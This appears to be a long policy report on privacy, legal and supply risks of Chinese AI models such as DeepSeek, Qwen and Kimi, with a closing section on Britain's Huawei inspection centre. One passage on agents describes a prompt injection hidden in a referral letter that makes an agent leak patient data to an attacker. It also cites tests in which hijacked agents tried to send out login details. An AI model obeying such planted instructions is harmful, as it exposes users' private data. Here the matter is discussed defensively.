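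The clearest evidence of harm to users' privacy comes from a security lapse at DeepSeek that involved no government. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz checked DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs going back to January 6, including readable chats and the secret keys that customers' programs use to identify themselves. DeepSeek quickly closed the database after Wiz reported it, but outsiders don't know whether anyone else had copied it first. Wiz looked only at the list of tables and a sample of the logs, so it could not say how many users the leak affected.

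### South Korea's findings

Regulators can demand records that researchers never see. DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on January 15, 2025, and the country's Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions on January 31. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on February 15 and gave the commission documents about its transfers of user data abroad.

The commission reported on April 24 that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, runs ByteDance's cloud service and had received the text of users' prompts as well as device data. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that this did not require the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April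 10.

The commission estimated that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users. Radio Free Asia also reports about 50,000 daily users over one month, and 50,000 × 30 is 1.5 million. If that is how the commission got its estimate, it counted each person once for every day they used the app.

The commission acted under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for transfers and publish its policy in Korean. Under the act, a recommendation becomes as binding as an order once the company accepts it. DeepSeek resumed downloads on April 28. *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that the company accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. DeepSeek had already added an age check and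 a setting that keeps prompts out of training.

This was a success for the regulator, but DeepSeek still stores users' data in China. The commission had objected only to undisclosed and unnecessary transfers.

### Italy's block and Berlin's complaint

Italy acted faster but achieved less. Its data-protection authority, the Garante, questioned DeepSeek on January 28, 2025. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had removed its app from Italian stores, had no plans to enter the Italian market, and did not fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante found that people who had already registered could still use the website.

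In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that DeepSeek had failed to inform users properly, show a legal basis for each use of their data, appoint an EU representative or cooperate with the inquiry. It treated storing the data in China as a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep data secure. DeepSeek later rewrote its policy for European users and appointed a representative after the Greek regulator ordered it to, but the Italian order was still in force a year later.

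Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, took a different legal route. In May 2025 Kamp asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the EU's conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On June 27 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) declared the transfers unlawful under Article 46(1) of the GDPR. That article requires a company to provide its own safeguards before transferring data to a country, such as China, whose protections the EU has not formally recognised as adequate. Kamp found that DeepSeek had given no convincing evidence of equivalent protection and that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access.

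Kamp then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. By August Google had refused to remove it and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both kept the app in their German stores. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this approach asks app stores to judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and legal in another.

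Christakis also doubts the legal ground. EU guidelines define a "transfer" as one organisation passing data to another. When a German types a question into DeepSeek's app, the data go straight from that person to DeepSeek, so on this reading Article 46 doesn't apply, though the security and transparency duties do. Kamp's office could answer that DeepSeek then passes the data to separate companies that process them in China, which may well count as a transfer. The Garante avoids the problem by relying on Article 32.

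DeepSeek satisfied regulators in Seoul but not in Rome or Berlin. To explain this, Christakis points to the Korean commission's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models that they had trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea also asked for changes that DeepSeek could make in weeks, while Kamp's demands would have required it to store German data elsewhere or show that Chinese law protects the data as well as European law does, which no company can guarantee.

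### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical help to police and state-security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies collect data for the same purposes. The agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures, but these take place inside the government.

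The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without the Chinese government's permission. A foreign investigator may therefore have trouble checking what DeepSeek has done with the data.

Lawyers disagree about how far China's intelligence law reaches, especially for data about foreigners. The law's exact wording may matter less than it seems, because a Chinese company has no independent court where it can challenge a demand from the security services.

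Little is known about how often the authorities use these powers. Beijing publishes no figures, and companies are not allowed to discuss intelligence requests. The best-documented case predates all three laws. In 2004, Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the police account information that helped them identify the journalist Shi Tao, who had emailed a government censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

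In a more recent case, Ireland's data-protection commission fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, partly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. TikTok had itself concluded in a legal assessment that Chinese laws on intelligence, counter-espionage and terrorism differ materially from EU standards. The company said that Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data. But it had also told the commission for years that it did not store such data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had found some there.

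The Chinese government has said it never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, but that does not rule out demands that are legal under Chinese law. Nobody has published evidence that Chinese officials obtained a foreigner's DeepSeek chats. The case for caution depends on the government's legal power to demand such data and the secrecy that would surround any demand.

### Four ways to run the same model

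Most of these concerns are about DeepSeek's servers, so they depend on how the user runs the model. Suppose a hospital group in Arizona wants to use a DeepSeek model to summarise patients' records.

| Set-up | Who receives the records | What no longer applies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek, in China | – | Chinese access laws, leaks from DeepSeek, use in training, tracking of the phone |
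| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek, in China | Tracking of the phone | Chinese access laws, leaks from DeepSeek |
| American host | The host | Chinese access to stored records, leaks from DeepSeek | The host's own logs and leaks, American access laws, flaws in the model |
| Hospital's own machines | Nobody else | The host's logs and leaks | The hospital's own security, flaws in the model, unsafe files and tools |

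A doctor who pastes notes into DeepSeek's app also gives the company their account and device details. The doctor can stop DeepSeek from training on their chats, but the notes still go to China.

With the API, the hospital's software sends the records, so DeepSeek doesn't collect data from the doctor's phone. But DeepSeek could receive far more data this way, because the software might send thousands of complete records overnight. DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people whose data arrive through another company's product. It leaves that company to inform them, so the patients would depend on the hospital for this information.

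If an American cloud company such as Microsoft runs the weights, DeepSeek receives no user data. NowSecure recommended this option, or self-hosting, to businesses that wanted the model without the app. The hospital must still check that the host runs the weights itself instead of forwarding the records to DeepSeek's API. The contract should forbid forwarding, and an auditor can check where the host's servers send data.

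A hospital that runs the model on its own machines needs to check the model's files before loading them. Christakis reports that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 weights on Hugging Face, but did find altered versions that could run any code they contained when loaded. Another company, HiddenLayer, warned that the official set-up asked users to turn on a setting that lets Python code supplied with a model run on their computers. Such code could copy the hospital's files to an outside server.

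Christakis's conclusion that self-hosting eliminates the problem of data crossing borders holds for a model that only answers questions. An agent that can use tools to search the web or send email can send data out even when the model runs on a hospital's own computers. The model writes a request, such as a web address to open, and the surrounding software carries it out. If a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to open an attacker's web page with the patient's name and diagnosis in the address, an agent that follows it will send both to the attacker.

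In CAISI's 2025 tests, hijacked agents built on R1-0528 tried to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the leading American models. But an American model with the same tools can leak data too. Even without an attacker, an agent that searches the web for a patient's rare symptoms gives those symptoms to the search company. A hospital can reduce the risk by letting the agent contact only a short list of approved addresses and by requiring a person to approve outgoing messages.

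Personal agents make the problem worse because people connect them to their email, calendars and files. In February 2026 China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent created by an Austrian programmer, could expose users to attacks and leaks. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and works with models from many companies, so users have to check the model's host and every connected tool to know where their data go.

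### The Justice Department's data rule

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect on April 8, 2025, already fits these distinctions. It limits deals that give certain kinds of data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries and people who mainly live there. The amounts that trigger the rule, counted over 12 months, include health data on more than 10,000 Americans, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices or human genomes from more than 100 people. Encrypting the data or removing names does not exempt it.

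The rule bans the sale of such data to covered persons outright. It allows contracts with suppliers, employees and some investors only if the American company follows security requirements that CISA wrote to keep covered persons from getting usable data.

If the Arizona hospitals sent 12,000 patients' records to DeepSeek's API in a year, they would have a supplier contract with a covered person. They could hardly meet CISA's requirements, because the model has to read the records to summarise them. If they ran the same weights themselves or used an American host, no covered person would receive the records and the rule would not apply. The model's country of origin does not matter, so the rule could apply if they used an American model and the host let engineers in Shenzhen open the records.

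The rule has gaps. A clinic with 8,000 patients could send all their records to DeepSeek without reaching the threshold for health data. The rule also does little about DeepSeek's consumer app, because the ban on data sales doesn't cover data that a company collects directly from the people it describes. Millions of Americans could each give the app their own medical history, leaving DeepSeek with far more health data than hospitals are allowed to send it. The rule doesn't cover source code or business plans either, because it protects only personal data and some data linked to the government.

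The rule is based on IEEPA, so the Berman amendment limits it too. The Justice Department reads the amendment's exemption as covering expressive material such as books and films, but not bulk records about people. That position is much easier to defend than a similar argument that the exemption doesn't cover published model weights.

### Complaints about American services

Before it blocked DeepSeek, Italy's Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over similar failures, including poor information for users, no valid legal basis for training on personal data and no proper age check. OpenAI cooperated, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company appealed. ChatGPT also leaked data in March 2023, when a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details. When the Korean commission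 presented its findings on DeepSeek, its head of investigations, Nam Seok, noted that services like ChatGPT also send data abroad, but said that DeepSeek had failed to tell users or get their permission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

The American government can also demand data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies compel American providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but the agencies don't need a warrant for each foreigner. They reported about 292,000 targets in 2024. In June 2025, a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never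 go to American authorities without France's consent.

The EU's highest court struck down agreements on sending data to the United States in 2015 and 2020, the second time because of American surveillance powers. A third agreement has been in place since 2023, and it gives Europeans a special court to hear their complaints. China has no such agreement with the EU. American companies can also challenge government demands for data before independent judges, and many publish how many demands they receive. These differences are substantial, but more is known about American surveillance partly because the United States publishes figures on it. China publishes none, so nobody can say which government reads more foreigners' data.

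Private parties can also get user data through the courts in America. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the newspapers and authors suing it over copyright. A German law firm that wants to keep its prompts from both American courts and Chinese security agencies would do best to run an open-weight model on its own machines, and many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

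## Who uses imported models and what it would cost to stop

Many organisations already run Chinese models on their own machines, but nobody knows how many. Downloading a model requires no contract with its developer, so researchers estimate use from public downloads, modified copies, traffic on shared platforms and companies' spending. Chinese open-weight models lead American open-weight models on nearly all of these measures, though the leading Chinese model varies by measure.

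### Downloads and derivatives

The most widely quoted figure is from Hugging Face (2026), which reported that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) had access to the site's internal records and could remove duplicate downloads. Among popular new models, they put China's share at 44.2% and the United States' at 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

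*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream language models. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American models 723 million times. The Chinese models had taken the lead in summer 2025. In August 2026, Hugging Face reported about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (CCPIT, *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, 2026). Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion includes downloads from other sites. CCPIT reports that figure as an all-time total, but Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports it as a six-month total.

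In Lambert and Brand's data, any request for a model's files counts as a download. A programmer whose automatic tests fetch the same small model 200 times a day adds 200 downloads a day, while a bank that copies a large model to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers adds one. The data also undercount use through cloud companies that keep their own copies, and they exclude downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope.

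Download totals mostly reflect small models. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and no model from 2026 has reached the top 25, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Lambert and Brand found that six small Qwen models had as many downloads in February 2026 as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Models of that size can sort emails or run on a phone, but they can't do the work of Claude or Kimi.

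Counts of derivative models show what developers build on. Hugging Face had 151,448 models derived from Qwen by August and was gaining about 200 a day, while Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, according to figures that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba claims over 300,000 for Qwen. Lambert and Brand use stricter rules that exclude repackaged copies, and found that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 had a Chinese base model. Their count relies on uploaders to name the base model and omits derivatives that companies keep private.

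Researchers have also moved toward Chinese models. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Chinese models make up 60.5% of the open-weight models used in scientific papers that use only one model family.

### Tokens and money

OpenRouter is an American marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens each one processes. In the week to November 22, 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026)). A year earlier, the platform handled 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one Chinese model was among the nine busiest.

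Seven of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data through December 7, are Chinese. They account for 125 trillion of the ten models' 147 trillion tokens, or 85%. One DeepSeek model processed more than half of the 147 trillion. The Chinese share of all traffic is harder to work out, because in November the models below the top nine handled about 80 trillion tokens.

OpenRouter's data don't include requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, or through a large cloud company. They also don't include the use of consumer apps or of models run on private servers. OpenRouter's users can compare prices and change models easily, so they probably choose cheap models more often than other customers do.

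Token counts are also a poor guide to value. In the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, writing software to a given plan, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro for 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

Surveys of companies cover some of the use that OpenRouter misses. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. Chinese models took 89% of their spending on open models, including 61% on Kimi, 15% on DeepSeek and only 3% on Qwen (观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026)). A company that runs downloaded weights pays whoever supplies the computers, often an American cloud provider, so this money did not necessarily go to Chinese AI companies, despite the article's headline.

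The 89% also applies to only a small part of companies' AI spending. Menlo estimated that companies use about 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month, more than three times OpenRouter's total traffic, at an average of $0.13 per million tokens. That comes to about $380 million a month, or $4.5 billion a year. Menlo put companies' total spending on AI in 2026 at $177 billion.

Ramp provides company payment cards and can see what its customers buy. Among customers that spend on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve many models, including Chinese ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026)). Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* calls this share an imperfect proxy and describes adoption of Chinese models as "still very low", with most of it at companies that use AI heavily. Kulp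 (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, also found that most businesses were still experimenting. Low adoption is consistent with the token counts if a few companies use Chinese models very intensively.

| Measure | What it counts | Leading Chinese family | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Requests for model files | Qwen | Heavy private use of one copy |
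| Derivative models | Modified models that people publish | Qwen | Models that companies modify and keep private |
| OpenRouter traffic | Tokens through one marketplace | DeepSeek | Direct, cloud and private use |
| Menlo survey | Companies' spending on open models | Kimi | Use that costs little |

A rule aimed at Kimi would affect companies with large AI budgets, while one aimed at Qwen would affect far more people, including students, researchers and hobbyists, many of whom spend nothing.

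### What three companies told Congress

Two House committees avoided some of these problems by asking companies directly. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April 2026 and to DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The report came out on November 20.

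The report gives the views of the two chairmen, both Republicans. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced it under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The report's facts about the three companies come mainly from the companies themselves, so they are more reliable than its conclusions about Beijing's motives. But a company under investigation has good reason to describe its Chinese models as safe and easy to replace.

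Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) quoted Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, in their letter as having publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap".

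DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its engineers had tried out or downloaded models from six or more Chinese developers, IANS reports. Its "non-trivial" uses involved 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run, so the total could be as little as $125,000. DoorDash said one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

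The American company Anysphere used a foreign model to build one for Cursor, its popular coding tool. It released the new model, Composer 2, in March 2026. Anysphere said Composer 2 could compete with top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. It had trained Composer 2 from one of Moonshot's Kimi models, but the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)).

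Airbnb and DoorDash said they had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the companies had broken a law in the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, which were all it read. None of the companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

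The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other models, some from the same families that American companies use. The tenders show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but they are weak evidence that Airbnb's copies are dangerous, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

The chairmen called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and others have been open about similar choices. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that the head of Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify have also used Chinese models. These examples show that Chinese models already do routine work at well-known American companies, though not how common such use is.

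### The price difference

dshr (2026) describes an experiment that gave the same work to leading American and Chinese models. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 did best. Fable 5 cost $48.99 and K3 cost $11.99. A company that ran a job of that size 1,000 times a month would pay about $49,000 for Fable 5 and $12,000 for K3. One experiment can't settle the ratio for every kind of work, but comparing the cost of a finished job has an advantage over comparing token prices, since one model may need many more tokens than another to reach the same answer.

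At Menlo's average prices, 10 billion tokens a month would cost $1,300 with open models ($0.13 per million) and $7,000 with closed ones ($0.70 per million). These averages exaggerate the price difference between models of equal quality, because companies use many small open models for simple work. When the investor Tunguz compared leading models in July 2026, the median open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, assuming nine in ten tokens were input.

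The same figures allow a rough estimate of what a complete switch would cost. Suppose Chinese models process 89% of the 2,900 trillion open-model tokens, in line with their share of spending, and every company moves that work to a closed model at the average price. The difference is $0.57 per million tokens:

2,900 trillion × 0.89 × $0.57 per million ≈ $1.5 billion a month

Companies would probably pay much less than that, because they would move some of the work to cheap American models and stop doing some of it. But the estimate leaves out the engineers' time, which could be the larger cost for a system like DoorDash's.

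Today's low prices may not last either. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state funds and subsidised computing power to stay in business. If that support shrank, the developers could raise the prices of their hosted services. Anyone running downloaded weights would be affected only when they wanted a newer model.

### What can change after a download

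Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can take back a copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has. Willison (2025) reports that in mid-2025 Alibaba's latest Qwen models came with the Apache 2.0 licence and Z.ai's with the MIT licence, while Moonshot had added its own conditions to the MIT licence for Kimi K2. The Apache licence expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable. Alibaba could choose stricter terms for its next model, but the Apache licence would still cover the models already released under it.

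Some newer licences make certain large commercial users negotiate with the developer, so they affect a company such as Anysphere more than a small clinic. A large company that wants the newest model may have to pay a Chinese company, or at least sign a contract with it. It would then lose one of the advantages Airbnb and DoorDash stressed to Congress, which was having no commercial relationship with the developer.

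Beijing could also cut off the supply of new models. According to the committees' report, Beijing has "reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models". If it did, Chinese developers might have to stop publishing weights or block foreign customers from their hosted services. Models already downloaded would keep working but fall behind newer ones. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and K3 eight months later, so a company that depended on the latest version would be affected within a year.

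Changing the host is easier, because any company with enough chips can run the same weights. A customer of one American provider can move to another and keep the same model. A customer who uses DeepSeek's own API depends on DeepSeek for both the model and the service.

Replacing the model itself takes more work. Engineers write instructions that suit one model and build tests around its typical mistakes. If they have trained it further on their own data, they have to repeat that training on the new model. In Menlo's survey, though, only 10% of AI developers did further training in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of those relied on outside partners.

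Users without customised models can leave quickly. In the week to December 7, traffic to Tencent's Hy4 flash on OpenRouter fell by 65%. The chairmen's warning that replacement can take months fits DoorDash's embedded system, but most of DoorDash's uses, by its own account, are closer to the OpenRouter case. (The chairmen compare the problem to removing Huawei's equipment from telephone networks, which cost billions of dollars.)

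### When Washington cut off American models

Users of American hosted services can lose access if the provider switches off a model, a risk that users of downloaded weights do not face. This happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the Commerce Department cited a possible jailbreak of the safeguards against hacking in its June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most capable models. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including American citizens.

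The restriction ended in stages. After about two weeks, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies. On July 1, Kitson described Fable 5 as still unavailable, but Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote the same day that the department had reversed its decision on that model. By August, Rai called the episode a "brief ban". OpenAI had meanwhile scaled back the rollout of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

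Competitors quickly used the interruption in their marketing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Qwen a day after that. In Japan, Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, treat all three announcements as responses to the American order. The order may well have influenced the timing and the slogans, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train.

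Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have built national models on Qwen. Both did so in 2025, months before the order, largely for technical reasons. Singapore's national AI programme wanted a model that worked well in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Malay. It had already adapted Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it added a version based on Qwen, which Alibaba had trained on text in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud business in Southeast Asia, so local companies can get support for it.

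In the Emirates, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the technology company G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. They started from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that had not yet been trained specifically for reasoning, which let them show what their own training added. In January 2026 the university released a second version, built on a base model it had trained itself. A country with enough money and chips can therefore use a Chinese model as a temporary starting point, though few countries have as much of either as the Emirates.

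The June order strengthened the case for such choices. Singapore's engineers have to accept whatever Alibaba trained into Qwen, including any political bias they fail to remove. But they have their own copy of the model's weights, so neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. An American open-weight model would give them the same protection.

### American open-weight substitutes

Several American models are candidates to replace imported ones. The committees found that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they had seen, behind six Chinese models. On December 1, eleven days after the committees' report, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model and promoted it as an American alternative. The Rundown AI reported that month that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much.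 Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

Ergo processed 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week on OpenRouter, only about 3% of what DeepSeek's leading model processed. Beam, from the American start-up Reflection, was not among the week's ten busiest models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came ninth with 4.6 trillion tokens, but this was for a free version, so it doesn't show how many customers would pay for the model. Thinking Machines, another American start-up, published the much larger Inkling in July under the Apache licence.

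Earlier releases suggest that developers will use an American open-weight model if it suits their needs. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and the time since its release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

Whether these models are good enough depends on the job. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model available. An American open-weight model could probably summarise Airbnb's support calls, and Airbnb could test this on a few thousand old cases before switching. Switching would be harder for Anysphere, because Cursor competes with the best coding tools and could lose customers if its base model were even slightly weaker. Anysphere would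 also have to repeat the training that turned Kimi into Composer 2.

American developers can withdraw from open models too. Meta's models handled 37% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's monthly top ten in January 2025, but a year later they had dropped off the list. Amazon and Nvidia have a commercial reason to keep publishing weights, since people who run open models need to rent or buy computers, but neither company has to release newer versions.

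## Earlier attempts to inspect foreign technology

Before Chinese models became popular, governments had to decide whether to inspect or remove other foreign technology that their citizens already used. Britain made the most thorough attempt at inspection. From 2010, engineers with high security clearance examined telephone-network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei at a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

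### Who ran and paid for the Huawei centre

Inspections started well after the equipment had arrived. BT, Britain's largest telephone company, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply its new network, and signed the contract in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. As more phone companies bought from Huawei, the government persuaded it to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in November 2010.

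Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 22 in early 2013 and 39 by the end of 2019. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. In 2013 the director, who controlled the centre's budget and hiring, was a former deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would make it harder for anyone but Huawei employees to see all the code, and recommended an oversight board instead. The board began work in 2014 with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

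The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major problems. Its audit for 2019 did find that Huawei had received three reports, all about minor flaws, before the government and the phone companies formally received them.

### What the inspectors could see

The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, test its equipment on copies of British phone networks, search its internal database of faults and question its engineers. But getting this access took years. Huawei did not begin to release all the types of code the centre needed until March 2012, and its deliveries appear to have been complete only since 2017.

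In June 2018 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, where the company described how it tracked software components. British officials then picked a component themselves and had queries run on Huawei's live development database. The component was OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt connections. Huawei was allowing its programmers to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known security flaws, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

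The inspectors also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL and 304 partial ones. Huawei had cut these to six full copies and 17 partial ones in the newer version, but that version still seemed to have ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei required its programmers to use safe functions when copying data in memory, but the inspectors found lines of code that kept a safe function's name and made it run the unsafe one. A search for forbidden names alone would have missed these lines.

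The centre evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. It was very good at finding ordinary security flaws.

### Matching the source code to the product

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. An inspector can learn about the equipment from source code only if that code produced the binary inside it. To check this, the centre tried to compile Huawei's source code with the same tools and settings Huawei had used, and compare the result with the binary Huawei had shipped. The two files did not have to be identical, but the inspectors had to be able to explain any differences. The board called this binary equivalence.

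The centre first tried this in 2011. The attempt failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had sent only the code for features that British companies had bought. By 2018 the centre had succeeded with one product, but British phone companies could not install that version because it depended on other versions that their networks did not have.

The main obstacle was the way Huawei built its software. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same code. The centre could not recreate many of these set-ups in Banbury. The board therefore reported in 2019 that nobody could be confident that the inspectors had read the same code that was running in British networks.

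The centre finally matched eight builds to their source code in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), but the checks were still a special project for Britain rather than a normal part of Huawei's process. Huawei had also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British phone companies, so the inspectors had to analyse the same product five times. A match confirmed that they had read the right code, but not that the code was secure.

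### Why the board offered only limited assurance

In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board was still satisfied that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it offered "only limited assurance", and it repeated this in 2019 and 2020. The board could not promise that the risks would stay manageable, because Huawei's engineering was poor and the company had no convincing plan to improve it. This did not mean that British networks had become less secure, since the phone companies now knew more about the flaws and could plan around them.

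Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board saw no detailed plan. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment. Huawei repaired them on time but added a command that could switch off other protections. The inspectors could make Huawei fix particular flaws but not write better software.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that directed the inspections, did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further, wrongly announcing that the board's report "confirms" that its equipment has no backdoors. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that "it is just impossible to go through that much code" and be sure of finding everything. A deliberate flaw can also look exactly like a mistake, and a spy who knew about one of the hundreds of accidental flaws might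 be able to use that instead.

### How American sanctions changed Britain's decision

In January 2020, after two years of limited assurance, the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks rather than ban it. The accompanying advice (NCSC, 2020) made continued inspection a condition.

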